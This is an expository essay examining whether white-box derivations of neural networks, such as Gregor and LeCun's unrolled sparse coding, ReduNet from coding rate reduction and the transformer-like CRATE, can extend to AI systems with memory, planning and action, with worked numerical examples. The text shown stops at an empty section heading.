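# Can White-Box Derivations of Neural Networks Extend to General AI Systems?

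## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the thing in it, by passing a list of numbers through a series of simple calculations. Engineers have mostly found good arrangements of these calculations by trial and error, and a training procedure then sets the numbers they use. The resulting network may work very well without anyone knowing what its parts are for. In a white-box derivation, a researcher instead starts from an objective (a quantity to make as large or as small as possible) and chooses an algorithm that improves it step by step. Each step becomes a layer of the network, so every operation has a known purpose before training begins.

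Yi Ma, a computer scientist at the University of Hong Kong and UC Berkeley, has developed this approach the furthest, with various collaborators. Their derivations yield a feedforward network and a network similar to the transformer, the type used in current language models. An AI system that remembers, plans and acts also contains other components, and it is much less clear how far the method applies to them.

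### Layers, parameters and training

A layer takes in a list of numbers $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and computes each number of its output in the same way:

$$y_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j + b_i\Big)$$

The network's parameters are the weights $W_{ij}$, which set how strongly each input counts, and the biases $b_i$, which shift the total. The function $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a non-linear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single round of multiplying and adding. In a feedforward network, the numbers pass through the layers once, from first to last.

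Training sets the parameters. It needs an objective, usually the average error on a collection of examples, and a way of reducing it. The simplest way is gradient descent. The gradient is a list that gives, for every parameter, how fast the error would rise if that parameter rose a little. The algorithm moves all the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction and then repeats:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - h\,\nabla L(\theta_k)$$

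Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together, $L$ for the error and $h$ for the step size. Progress is slow when $h$ is tiny, but if $h$ is too large the step overshoots and the error may not fall at all.

Backpropagation computes the gradient. A network is a chain of functions, so the chain rule of calculus gives its derivative as a product with one factor per layer. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that Ma co-wrote, explains that the order of multiplication affects how much computation is needed. The computation grows with the number of quantities going in if the multiplication starts from the input end, and with the number coming out if it starts from the output end. A training error is a single number that depends on millions of parameters or more, so it takes less computation to start from the error and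 work backwards through the layers.

None of this explains what a particular weight does. *Algorithm Unrolling* (Monga, Li and Eldar, 2019), a survey of methods for signals and images, contrasts such networks with the field's older iterative algorithms. People can interpret those algorithms because they are built from a model of the problem, and each quantity in them stands for something.

### Turning an algorithm into a network

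Unrolled optimisation joins the two: it writes each step of an iterative algorithm as one layer of a network. A case with a single variable shows the whole procedure. Suppose an instrument gives a reading $x$ that is twice the quantity $z$ one wants to know. A sensible objective, to make as small as possible, is

$$F(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}(2z - x)^2$$

Its derivative is $4z - 2x$. One step of gradient descent with step size 0.1 therefore replaces $z$ with $z - 0.1(4z - 2x)$, which simplifies to $0.6z + 0.2x$. Start from $z = 0$ and take two steps:

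- Layer 1 computes $z_1 = 0.6 \times 0 + 0.2x$.
- Layer 2 computes $z_2 = 0.6z_1 + 0.2x$.

A two-layer network with weights 0.6 and 0.2 receives a reading of 10, for which the right answer is 5. The first layer gives 2 and the second gives 3.2, so the objective drops from 50 to 18 and then to 6.48. We know what the 0.6 is for without probing the network.

It still lacks the non-linear function, but a small change to the objective supplies one. If we require $z$ to be zero or more and add $z$ itself to the objective as a penalty, the matching step becomes $\max(0.6z + 0.2x - 0.1,\ 0)$. This is a ReLU layer with a bias of −0.1, and it cuts off at zero because the new objective pushes small values of $z$ to zero.

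So far every number comes from the formula, but the weights can also be treated as parameters and learned from readings paired with correct answers. In the version without the penalty, training might produce a weight of 0 for the previous value and 0.5 for the reading, which corresponds to a better step size and gives the right answer in one step. It might equally produce a first layer that computes $2x$ and a second that computes $-z_1 + 2.5x$. For a reading of 10, the first layer then gives 20, which raises the objective from 50 to 450 instead of lowering it, yet the second layer gives exactly 5, the correct answer. End-to-end training uses only the error in the final answer, so the derivation alone does not establish what the layers of the trained network do, and this has to be measured.

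*Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (Gregor and LeCun, 2010) was the first paper to unroll an algorithm in this way. Sparse coding means describing a signal as a combination of a few building blocks from a large dictionary. Its standard objective extends the single-variable one above to many variables, adding the squared error of the reconstruction to a penalty on the size of the coefficients. A well-known algorithm for sparse coding is the Iterative Shrinkage and Thresholding Algorithm (ISTA), which alternates a linear operation with a step that pulls every coefficient towards zero and sets the small ones to exactly zero. Gregor and LeCun fixed the number of iterations, turned the matrices into parameters and trained the result by backpropagation.

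They wanted speed, and the trained network reached a given level of performance about 20 times faster than an accelerated form of ISTA, according to Monga and colleagues. A trainable version of a different method, coordinate descent, matched the original's error with a tenth of the computation. Later researchers let the matrices differ from layer to layer, which ISTA does not do. Monga and colleagues note that such departures can improve performance considerably, but each one also weakens the connection between the network and the algorithm that was supposed to explain it.

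Ma, Tsao and Shum (2022), in *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence*, credit Gregor and LeCun and apply the same technique to a different objective, rate reduction. This is roughly the number of bits one saves in storing data by knowing which group each item belongs to. They also warn against confusing the two optimisations involved. The layers change the features (the numbers that represent one particular input) afresh for every input, whereas training changes the parameters, which persist from one input to the next. In the paper's feedforward network, one can calculate each layer's parameters directly from the features that reach it, and fine-tuning them by backpropagation is optional.

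### Derivation and after-the-fact interpretation

Most research on the insides of neural networks works in the opposite direction from white-box derivation. This after-the-fact interpretation starts with a trained network and tries to find out what its parts do. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small additional network. Researchers record the trained network's internal features on many inputs, then train the autoencoder to rewrite each record as a combination of a few items from a long list, hoping that individual items will make sense to a person. In computer code, for instance, they might look for one item that tracks the programming language and another that tracks an unclosed bracket.

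Deriving a network and interpreting a trained one involve overlapping mathematics. Buchanan and colleagues show that the encoder of a sparse autoencoder has the same form as a single layer of Gregor and LeCun's network, although the two are trained differently. But the two approaches provide different kinds of evidence. Researchers who derive a network know what each operation is meant to do, for any data, but may be wrong about what it does after training. Interpreting a trained network teaches them something about that network as it is, including things nobody intended, though they may have to start again with the next one.

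### What a derivation might explain

The form of a network is its operations and the connections between them, before training has set any values. Unrolling explains form more directly than it explains anything else about the network. In the single-variable case, the objective and the choice of gradient descent explain the multiplication, the addition, the cut at zero, and why there are several layers rather than one.

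Learned content is what the values set by training encode, and a derivation explains much less of it. The sparse coding objective explains why each layer has a dictionary, but it isn't enough to predict that a network trained on photographs will have an entry for wheels. A language model's facts, grammar and habits of argument are all learned content, so two models of identical form can differ in nearly everything a user cares about.

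The behaviour of a system built around a network also needs explaining. A feedforward network only maps an input to an output. An AI system may keep a memory, so that earlier events affect what it does later. It may plan, choosing actions by first computing their expected consequences. It acts, and it receives the results of its actions as new input. Networks are often components of such systems. In AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, networks estimated which moves were promising and who was winning, and a search procedure built around them explored possible continuations. Even if we knew the purpose of every layer in those networks, we would still need to explain the search.

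Feedback between action and result adds another difficulty, because even a fully transparent controller does not by itself determine how the system will behave. Buchanan and colleagues write a system with feedback as $x_{n+1} = f(x_n, u_n)$ with $u_n = h(x_n)$, where the next state of the world depends on the present state and on an action, and the action depends on the present state. For example, if a pole's tilt grows by a tenth at each step when left alone, and a controller pushes back by three tenths of the tilt, the tilt shrinks to 0.8 of its value at each step and the pole comes upright. If the motor is connected backwards, the same controller multiplies the tilt by 1.4 at each step and the pole falls over. The controller $h$ is the same single multiplication in both cases, but reversing the motor changes $f$.

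### Two principles and an open question

Ma and colleagues nevertheless hope for a general account. They propose two principles, which they believe govern "any intelligent system, artificial or natural".

The principle of parsimony concerns what to learn. An intelligent system should find low-dimensional structure in its observations and reorganise it in the most compact and structured way. Data have low-dimensional structure when they vary in far fewer ways than their raw size would allow. An image may have millions of pixels, yet all the images of a rotating pen lie along a single curve, because only the angle changes. Ma and colleagues argue that if the world had no such regularities, there would be nothing worth learning. They do not equate parsimony with the greatest possible compression, which nobody can compute efficiently and which would leave the data without usable structure.

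The principle of self-consistency concerns how to learn. The system should be able to regenerate its observations from the compact representation, and it should minimise the difference between the observed and regenerated data, measured in its own representation. Parsimony and self-consistency each rule out a trivial way of satisfying the other. A classifier that reduces every picture of an apple to the word "apple" is parsimonious, but no one could recover the picture from the word. A system that copies everything it sees is self-consistent but has learned no structure.

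The support for these principles comes mainly from images, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge where they go beyond it. In a footnote, they limit the white-box account to deep networks and call the interpretation of "AI in general" an open research topic. Their idea that the two principles yield a "universal learning engine" is a conjecture, and they present the extension to three-dimensional vision and decision making as "more speculative thoughts". They suggest that reward plays a similar role in decision making to rate reduction, because it measures how good a policy is. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The parallel is loose, because rate reduction comes with an algorithm whose steps become layers, whereas their formula for expected reward defines a good policy without specifying what form it takes. They also concede that the two principles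 may not cover everything, and that the mechanisms behind symbolic and logical inference remain elusive.

Four years later, Buchanan and colleagues make a narrower claim in their book, subtitled *A Mathematical Theory of Memory*. They present it as a first attempt at a theory of intelligence at the level of learning empirical knowledge, and hold that its principles apply to animals and machines. But they find no rigorous evidence that the same mechanisms would suffice for higher abilities such as mathematical abstraction and logical deduction, which they leave as open problems.

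The question has to be asked separately for memory, planning, action and reasoning. For each part, can a researcher state an objective and an algorithm for optimising it from which the part's form follows? Merely having an objective is not enough, since anyone can attach a reward to a system of any design. If such a derivation exists, does the part still improve the objective once training has set its parameters? And if every part passes both tests, how well can we predict what the whole system will do in an environment that responds to its actions?

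## Coding rate reduction and the feedforward network derived from it

Ma and his collaborators derive their feedforward network, ReduNet, from an objective that counts bits. Suppose we want to store $n$ vectors of $d$ numbers each, and can accept an error of about $\epsilon$ in each vector. The coding rate is roughly the number of bits this takes per vector:

$$R(Z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\det\big(I + \alpha ZZ^\top\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{d}{n\epsilon^2}$$

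The vectors are the columns of the matrix $Z$. The product $ZZ^\top$ is a $d \times d$ matrix that measures how far the vectors extend in each direction. The matrix $I$ is the identity, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The determinant, $\det$, is the factor by which a matrix multiplies volumes.

Buchanan and colleagues obtain the formula by packing spheres. They treat the region the vectors occupy as an ellipsoid, fill it with numbered balls of radius $\epsilon$, and store for each vector only the number of the ball it falls in. Anyone who has the numbering can recover the vector to within about $\epsilon$ from the ball's centre. The number of balls is about the volume of the region divided by the volume of one ball, and this ratio is the square root of the determinant. Labelling $N$ balls takes $\log_2 N$ bits, and the logarithm turns the square root into the ½ in front. The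 identity matrix represents a margin of error around the vectors, so even a perfectly flat set has some volume.

Data often come in groups, such as photographs of birds and photographs of ships, and each group may fill much less space than all the data together. If we know the groups, we can number the balls for each one separately. With $n_j$ vectors in group $j$, forming the matrix $Z_j$, the average rate is

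$$R^c(Z) = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\det\big(I + \alpha_j Z_jZ_j^\top\big), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{d}{n_j\epsilon^2}$$

and the rate reduction is the difference, $\Delta R = R - R^c$.

Take four unit vectors in the plane, in two groups of two, and choose $\epsilon$ so that $\alpha = 1$. Each group has half the vectors, so $\alpha_j = 2$. Suppose first that all four lie on the horizontal axis. Then $ZZ^\top$ has a 4 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, the determinant is $5 \times 1 = 5$, and $R = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 5 = 1.161$ bits. For a single group, the corner entry is 2, which $\alpha_j$ doubles to 4, so the determinant is again 5 and $R^c$ is also 1.161 bits. The reduction is zero because both groups lie on the same line, so knowing which group a vector belongs to doesn't help encode it.

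If the second group moves to the vertical axis, both diagonal entries of $ZZ^\top$ are 2, the determinant is $3 \times 3 = 9$, and $R$ rises to 1.585 bits, which corresponds to three balls. Nothing has changed within either group, so $R^c$ stays the same.

| Position of the two groups | $R$ (bits) | $R^c$ (bits) | $\Delta R$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same axis | 1.161 | 1.161 | 0 |
| Axes 45° apart | 1.404 | 1.161 | 0.243 |
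| Axes at right angles | 1.585 | 1.161 | 0.424 |

Rate reduction is better understood as a measure of how distinct the groups are than as a saving on the whole file. The 0.424-bit figure excludes the one bit needed to record which of two equal groups a vector belongs to, because $R^c$ leaves that bit out.

The precision $\epsilon$ affects what counts as a group. Buchanan and colleagues describe an example in which an algorithm searched for the grouping with the lowest coding rate for 358 noisy points from two lines and a plane in three-dimensional space. With a very small $\epsilon$, it left the points in separate groups, and with a very large one, it merged them all. It found the correct three groups when $\epsilon$ was close to the size of the noise. The changes between these regimes are sharp, and Buchanan and colleagues know of no rigorous explanation for them.

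### What the best features look like

Chan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *ReduNet*, prove a theorem about the features that maximise rate reduction. $\Delta R$ grows when one simply scales the features up, so they fix the total squared length of each group's features. They also limit group $j$ to at most $d_j$ dimensions. If the space has at least as many dimensions as these limits add up to, and $\epsilon$ is small enough, then at the maximum:

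- The groups lie in subspaces (lines, planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents through the origin) at right angles to one another.
- Each group uses all the dimensions it may use, and its features spread equally along all of them, except perhaps one that gets less.

The proof of the first part extends the example. Rotating a whole group does not change that group's own rate, while the rate of all the data together is highest when the groups are perpendicular.

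The second part distinguishes rate reduction from cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers, which penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability. Networks trained on cross-entropy for long enough tend to shrink each class to a single point, an effect called neural collapse. This would make $R^c$ small, but it would also make $R$ small, so rate reduction is higher for features that keep the differences between individual birds.

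The theorem treats the features as points that can be placed anywhere, so it doesn't establish that a network, or any particular algorithm, will reach the arrangement it describes. Buchanan and colleagues partly address this for a version of the objective that replaces the fixed lengths with a penalty on squared length. Every local maximum of that version has perpendicular subspaces. Every other point where the gradient vanishes has a direction in which the objective increases, so gradient ascent from a random start almost surely reaches a local maximum.

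This is weaker than it sounds, because the conditions allow a group to end up with no dimensions. With two equal groups in the plane, giving both axes to one group and shrinking the other to zero gives the same objective value as giving each group one axis. ReduNet rules this out by keeping every feature at length one, but then the result about gradient ascent doesn't directly apply to it. ReduNet also starts from the data rather than from a random point.

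Chan and colleagues first tested the rate reduction objective on ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier. They trained it on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. It reached 94.0% accuracy with rate reduction and 93.9% with cross-entropy. When they replaced half the training labels with random ones, accuracy was 84.3% with rate reduction and 60.3% with cross-entropy. The features of each class spread over more than ten dimensions, which is consistent with the theorem. Rate reduction is evidently a usable objective, and more robust than cross-entropy when labels are wrong. But engineers arrived at ResNet-18 by trial and error, so its success here doesn't explain why its layers have the form they do.

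### From the gradient to a layer

To derive a network, Chan and colleagues ask which way each feature should move to increase $\Delta R$ fastest. For a feature $z$ in group $j$, the gradient is (up to a constant that the step size absorbs)

$$E z - \gamma_j C_j z$$

$$E = \alpha\big(I + \alpha ZZ^\top\big)^{-1}, \qquad C_j = \alpha_j\big(I + \alpha_j Z_jZ_j^\top\big)^{-1}, \qquad \gamma_j = \frac{n_j}{n}$$

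$E$ comes from the first term of the objective and expands the whole set of features. It multiplies the part of $z$ in each direction by a factor that is small where the features already extend far and larger where they do not, so adding $Ez$ moves the features into unused space. $C_j$ applies the same kind of scaling to one group alone. It almost removes the part of $z$ in the group's own subspace and keeps the part outside it. Because this term has a minus sign, the update subtracts the outside part, which compresses the group.

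In statistical terms, $Ez$ is proportional to the residual of a ridge regression, which is the part of $z$ left over after predicting it from all the features with a penalty on large coefficients.

One step on the four vectors illustrates both operators. The axes start 45° apart, and the step size is 1. For the feature $(1, 0)$ in the first group, $Ez$ is $(0.286, -0.143)$ and $\gamma_1 C_1 z$ is $(0.2, 0)$. The feature moves to $(1.086, -0.143)$, and after rescaling to length one it points 7.5° below the horizontal. The second group turns by the same amount in the opposite direction. The angle between the groups grows from 45° to 60°, and the rate reduction rises from 0.243 to 0.339 bits. If both groups had started on the same axis, $Ez$ and $C_jz$ would both have pointed along it, so no number of steps could have separated the groups.

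So far the calculation uses the label of every feature, but a new photograph comes without one. ReduNet therefore estimates the group from the quantities it has already computed. Since $C_j z$ is short when $z$ fits group $j$, a natural estimate of the probability that $z$ belongs there is

$$\hat\pi_j(z) = \frac{e^{-\lambda\|C_j z\|}}{\sum_i e^{-\lambda\|C_i z\|}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how decisive the estimate is. For the feature $(1, 0)$ before its step, $\|C_1z\|$ is 0.4 and $\|C_2z\|$ is 1.44. With $\lambda = 1$ the layer gives its true group a probability of 74%, and with $\lambda = 5$ more than 99%. This soft assignment supplies the non-linear function that a network needs. A complete layer is

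$$z_{\ell+1} = \text{rescale}\Big[z_\ell + h\Big(E_\ell z_\ell - \sum_j \gamma_j\,\hat\pi_j(z_\ell)\,C_{\ell,j}\,z_\ell\Big)\Big]$$

where $\ell$ numbers the layers, $h$ is the step size and rescaling brings the feature back to length one.

Several parts of this formula resemble designs that engineers found by experiment. The first $z_\ell$ inside the brackets passes the layer's input on unchanged, like the skip connections in ResNet. The operators $C_{\ell,j}$ are applied in parallel and weighted, much as in a mixture of experts, where several sub-networks process an input and a gate sets how much each contributes.

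In *Deep Networks from the Principle of Rate Reduction*, the first version of the derivation, Chan, Yu and colleagues (2020) wrote that the objective fully determines both the network's structure and its parameters, "without any other priors, heuristics or post training". The following year they claimed this only for the structure and allowed for later fine-tuning.

Even the narrower claim seems too strong. The gradient is undefined for a feature with no label, so the network has to guess the feature's group. It does this with an exponential formula, which Chan and colleagues say they chose mostly for its simplicity. They show that ReLUs could replace it under stricter assumptions about the features. A faster method of ascent would also produce a different network, with connections that skip a layer. The objective explains why there is an expanding and a compressing operator, but the layer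 as a whole also depends on the method of ascent and the rule for guessing the group.

### Building the layers forward

ReduNet can be built without backpropagation. The construction takes the training data as the first set of features and computes the parameters of layer 1, $E_1$ and every $C_{1,j}$, from those features and their labels. It then passes all the training examples through layer 1, computes $E_2$ and every $C_{2,j}$ from the resulting features, and repeats this for each later layer. In the example with four vectors, the second layer's matrices would come from the groups at 60°.

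Construction can stop when another layer no longer increases the rate reduction enough to justify adding it, which gives the network's depth a meaning it usually lacks. To classify a new input, ReduNet applies the stored matrices in order and picks the group whose subspace is closest to the result. The labels are used only to compute the matrices, and the construction never compares a prediction with the correct label.

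### Why convolutions appear

A picture of a bird is still a picture of a bird if the bird moves to the left. Chan and colleagues build this into the objective by placing every shifted copy of an example in the same group as the original, with the picture wrapping around at its edges. For a one-dimensional signal, the shifted copies form a circulant matrix, in which each column is the previous one shifted down one place. Sums, products and inverses of circulant matrices are also circulant, so $E$ and every $C_j$ must be circulant. Multiplying by a circulant matrix applies the same list of weights at every position. This is a convolution, the basic operation of most image networks before the transformer. The convolution follows from the symmetry of the data, so nobody has to choose it. The same argument works for two-dimensional images.

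The derived filters are as large as the signal, though. Designers of convolutional networks usually prefer filters a few pixels wide, and the derivation doesn't explain that preference.

Including all the shifts also prevents rate reduction from distinguishing the groups, because the shifts of most signals span the whole space, so every group fills it. For example, the signal $(1, 0, 0)$ and its shifts $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$ span all of three-dimensional space. Chan and colleagues therefore first pass the signal through many different filters, each of which produces a separate channel, and set weak or negative responses to zero. This should keep the groups apart if the signals in each class consist of a few motifs that other classes do not share.

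In their experiments, the filters at this stage were random. The stage has a clear purpose, but it isn't a step of gradient ascent on rate reduction. With several channels, the matrix inverse in $E$ mixes them, which gives a reason to combine channels at every layer instead of processing each one separately.

### Experiments and costs

The simplest test used three clusters of 500 points each on the surface of a sphere. Chan and colleagues built a network of 2,000 layers to show that the construction stays stable at that depth, although a couple of hundred would have been enough for the task. Each cluster contracted to a single point, and new points from the same distributions were mapped to the same places. The 2021 paper gives the final angle between clusters as 45° in one sentence and calls the clusters orthogonal in another. Buchanan and colleagues, describing the same experiment, give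 90°, which agrees with the theorem.

The tests on real images used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For rotation, the researchers built a 40-layer network from 100 images, ten of each digit. It mapped the ten digits, in all their rotated versions, to ten nearly perpendicular subspaces. Rate reduction rose from layer to layer on both the training images and 100 new ones. A 25-layer network for shifted digits, also built from 100 images, gave similar results. These measurements of rate reduction are the most direct support for the derivation because they cover the quantity the layers are supposed to increase, not just the final answer.

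Chan and colleagues built a 30-layer network from 500 images and tested it on MNIST's 10,000 test images. It classified 89.8% of them correctly without any backpropagation. They then added a final classification layer and trained the network by backpropagation on the whole training set of 60,000 images. It reached 97.8% accuracy when training began from the constructed values, compared with 93.2% from random values.

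The constructed parameters are a good starting point for training. Reaching almost 90% accuracy on MNIST from 50 examples of each digit, with no iterative training of the weights, is impressive, but convolutional networks had already passed 99% by the late 1990s. Chan and colleagues say that they were not trying to set records. A bigger reservation is that the fine-tuning minimised cross-entropy instead of maximising rate reduction, so the gain from 89.8% to 97.8% does not show whether the layers still increased the objective used to explain them.

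The construction requires a lot of computation because inverting the matrix for a single operator takes on the order of $p^3C^3$ calculations, where $p$ is the number of positions and $C$ the number of channels. The Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal in terms of its frequencies, splits a circulant matrix into small independent blocks and lowers this to the order of $pC^3$. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that reduces the number of calculations by a factor of more than 600,000.

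Even so, every layer needs one expanding operator and a compressing operator for each group. With 16 channels, ten groups and 30 layers, as in the accuracy test, the filters contain about 66 million numbers before any redundancy among them is exploited, which is a lot for recognising digits. Each additional group also adds an operator to every layer, so a thousand classes would need 1,001 operators per layer.

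Buchanan and colleagues accept that ReduNet is not very practical. Besides the computation each layer requires, they note that the computed operators may improve the objective so slowly that a network might need thousands of layers. They propose learning the operators by backpropagation instead, as Gregor and LeCun did for sparse coding, and they do this in deriving CRATE, a network similar to the transformer. Learning the operators makes the network more useful, but then not every parameter has a known value and a known reason for it.

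### What the construction assumes

ReduNet requires someone to supply the groups, because the matrices $C_j$ are undefined without them. All the experiments above on real images used class labels. Buchanan and colleagues describe a version of the objective that needs no labels because it treats distorted copies of one photograph as a group. A ResNet-18 trained on an adjusted form of it sorted CIFAR-10 images into their classes with 68.4% accuracy, against 62.3% for the best other method compared. But ResNet-18 is again an ordinary network, and the objective needed a separate determinant for every photograph, which takes too much computation on large collections. Some photographs also have no single right group, such as a street scene with a car, a tree and a dog.

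The formula for the coding rate assumes that the features in each group follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) or lie on a subspace. For most other distributions in many dimensions, nobody can compute the corresponding number of bits. The assumption matters at every layer, not just for the final features, because ReduNet computes its operators from the current features, beginning with the data, and estimates which group a feature belongs to by its distance from a subspace. Chan and colleagues therefore expect the basic version to work when each class is already close to a subspace or a Gaussian. They acknowledge that real classes of images can be strongly curved or fall into several separate clusters.

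The theorem about the optimum also requires a rough estimate of how many dimensions each group needs. This is hard to determine, and Chan and colleagues chose the number by trying different values. The features must also have enough dimensions for all the groups to be perpendicular. Ten groups of ten dimensions need features of length 100, and a thousand such groups need a length of 10,000. With fewer dimensions, the theorem no longer guarantees perpendicular subspaces, although in small experiments the groups still tended to move as far apart as possible.

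Finally, the framework treats data as a collection of separate vectors with no order in time. Chan and colleagues note that it doesn't yet cover the dynamical structure of data in areas such as control and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring. Reordering the columns of $Z$ along with their labels doesn't change $R$, $R^c$ or any operator in the network. Unless the vectors themselves encode when events happened, the objective has the same value for a sequence of events and its reverse.

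## Sparse rate reduction and the transformer derived from it

*White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (Yu, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) changes the rate reduction objective so that it applies to the parts of a single image or text and needs no class labels. Unrolling the new objective produces CRATE, a network whose layers look much like those of a transformer.

### Tokens and attention

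A transformer works on a set of vectors called tokens. Each token stands for a word or part of a word in text, and usually for a small square patch in an image. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels cut into patches of 16 × 16 gives 196 tokens. The network adds a vector to each token to encode its position, because the operations that follow would otherwise treat the tokens as an unordered set.

Each layer has two blocks. The first, attention, combines information from different tokens. An attention head multiplies every token by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the head takes the inner product of that token's query with every key. It then applies the softmax (the exponential formula ReduNet also uses to estimate a feature's group) to turn these scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. Several heads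 work in parallel, and an output matrix combines their results.

The second block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. It uses one matrix to make the token longer, usually by a factor of four. It then applies a simple non-linear function to every entry and uses a second matrix to restore the original length. Both blocks have skip connections, so each adds its result to its input.

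### The objective

In CRATE, the matrix $Z$ holds the $n$ tokens of a single image or text. Instead of labelled groups there are $K$ subspaces of $p$ dimensions each. A matrix $U_k$ describes subspace $k$, and multiplying a token by $U_k^\top$ gives its $p$ coordinates there. The objective, sparse rate reduction, is to make the following as large as possible:

$$R(Z) - R^c(Z;U) - \lambda\|Z\|_0$$

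$$R^c(Z;U) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\big(I + \beta\,(U_k^\top Z)^\top(U_k^\top Z)\big), \qquad \beta = \frac{p}{n\epsilon^2}$$

$R$ is the coding rate of all the tokens together, as before. $R^c$ is now the sum of the coding rates of the tokens' projections onto the subspaces. The last term is a penalty of $\lambda$ for each non-zero entry of $Z$. The formula uses no labels. A street scene no longer has to belong to one group, because patches of the car and patches of the tree can lie near different subspaces.

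Rate reduction stays the same when all the features are rotated together, so the penalty on non-zero entries is added to favour features that line up with the coordinate axes. For example, rotating both perpendicular groups in the previous section's example by 45° would not change their rate reduction. The penalty would change, because a vector on an axis has one non-zero entry and a vector at 45° has two.

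Improving all three terms at once is difficult, so Yu and colleagues alternate between two steps in each layer. The first step lowers $R^c$, and the second aims to increase the remaining terms, $R(Z) - \lambda\|Z\|_0$.

### The first half-step: compression as attention

The gradient of $R^c$ is, up to a constant,

$$\beta\sum_k U_kU_k^\top Z\,(I + \beta A_k)^{-1}, \qquad A_k = (U_k^\top Z)^\top(U_k^\top Z)$$

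$A_k$ has one row and one column per token, and each entry is the inner product of two tokens' coordinates in subspace $k$. This is already a table of similarities between tokens. Yu and colleagues make three changes to get from here to attention:

- They replace the costly inverse with the first two terms of its series expansion, $I - \beta A_k$.
- They replace $A_k$ with $\mathrm{softmax}(A_k)$, so that each token draws mainly on tokens that resemble it in that subspace.
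- They assume that the subspaces are nearly perpendicular and together fill the space, which makes $\sum_k U_kU_k^\top Z$ roughly equal to $Z$.

A gradient step of size $h$ then becomes

$$Z_{\ell+1/2} = (1 - h\beta)\,Z_\ell + h\beta^2\sum_k U_k\,\big[U_k^\top Z_\ell\;\mathrm{softmax}(A_k)\big]$$

The part in square brackets is an attention head whose query, key and value are all the same vector, $U_k^\top z$. The $U_k$ in front of the brackets serves as the output matrix. Yu and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton had already suggested using one matrix for the query, key and value.

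For example, three tokens might have the coordinates 2, 1.5 and −1 in a single one-dimensional subspace, with $\beta = 1$ and $h = 0.5$. The first token's similarities to the three are 4, 3 and −2. The softmax turns these into weights of 73%, 27% and less than 1%, and the weighted average of the coordinates is 1.86. The token moves halfway to this average, to 1.93. The second token moves from 1.5 to 1.66, so the distance between these two similar tokens shrinks from 0.50 to 0.27.

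The series approximation is close to the true gradient only when $\beta A_k$ is small. Along a direction where $\beta A_k$ has size 0.1, the inverse multiplies by 0.91 and the approximation by 0.90. At size 1 the figures are 0.5 and 0, and at size 4 they are 0.2 and −3. The size is large where many tokens line up, which is the structure the method is meant to find. The softmax keeps the values bounded because its weights lie between zero and one, but it isn't a numerical approximation. Yu and colleagues choose it because it selects similar tokens.

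They also give a second argument for attention, based on removing noise. Suppose a single token lies on one of several subspaces and someone has added random noise of size $\sigma$ to it. The best estimate of the clean token is then approximately

$$\sum_k w_k\,U_kU_k^\top x, \qquad w = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{\|U_1^\top x\|^2}{2\sigma^2},\ldots,\frac{\|U_K^\top x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

If the subspaces are the two axes of the plane, $\sigma$ is 1, and the token is (3, 1), then the weights are 98% and 2% and the estimate is (2.95, 0.02), which removes most of the noise. For a single token, Yu and colleagues describe CRATE's attention as the same operation with one minor difference in how it combines the heads. That difference seems important, because the softmax in the formula above compares subspaces, while the softmax in attention compares tokens. With only one token, every head gives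 it a weight of one, so the heads add up to (3, 1) again and remove no noise. The denoising argument makes it plausible that a good network would project tokens onto subspaces and weight the results, but it gives much weaker support for the particular weights that attention uses.

### The second half-step: shrinkage in place of the MLP

The gradient of $R$ also contains a large matrix inverse. Yu and colleagues avoid it by introducing a square dictionary $D$ whose columns are nearly perpendicular. They look for a sparse $Z_{\ell+1}$ such that $DZ_{\ell+1}$ reproduces the tokens from the first half-step. Multiplying by such a dictionary is almost a rotation, which leaves the coding rate unchanged, so they treat $R$ as constant and concentrate on sparsity. This gives the sparse coding problem that Gregor and LeCun unrolled, with the added condition that no entry may be negative. One ISTA step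 on it is

$$Z_{\ell+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(Z_{\ell+1/2} + \eta D^\top(Z_{\ell+1/2} - DZ_{\ell+1/2}) - \eta\lambda\big)$$

In the experiments, both the step size $\eta$ and the penalty $\lambda$ were 0.1. If the columns of $D$ are exactly perpendicular and have length one, the formula simplifies to $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9z + 0.1D^\top z - 0.01)$ for each token $z$. The block keeps most of the token, adds a small multiple of its dictionary coefficients $D^\top z$, subtracts a small constant and sets negative entries to zero. Because the constant is so small, most of the zeros probably come from the ban on negative entries rather than from the penalty.

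This replaces the MLP and has an eighth of its parameters, because it uses one $d \times d$ matrix instead of two $d \times 4d$ matrices. In the attention block, a single matrix replaces the separate query, key and value matrices. CRATE-Base therefore has 22.8 million parameters, while an ordinary vision transformer of the same width and depth has about 86 million.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the move from $R - \lambda\|Z\|_0$ to sparse coding is heuristic. In an appendix they derive a similar block more carefully, assuming that the tokens have length one and are perpendicular to one another, which they expect to hold roughly before training. But this assumption is hard to reconcile with the first half-step, which relies on tokens in the same subspace being similar. Perpendicular tokens also have the highest possible $R$ for their length, so the assumption removes the need for a step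 that increases $R$.

### What comes from training, and where the network departs from the derivation

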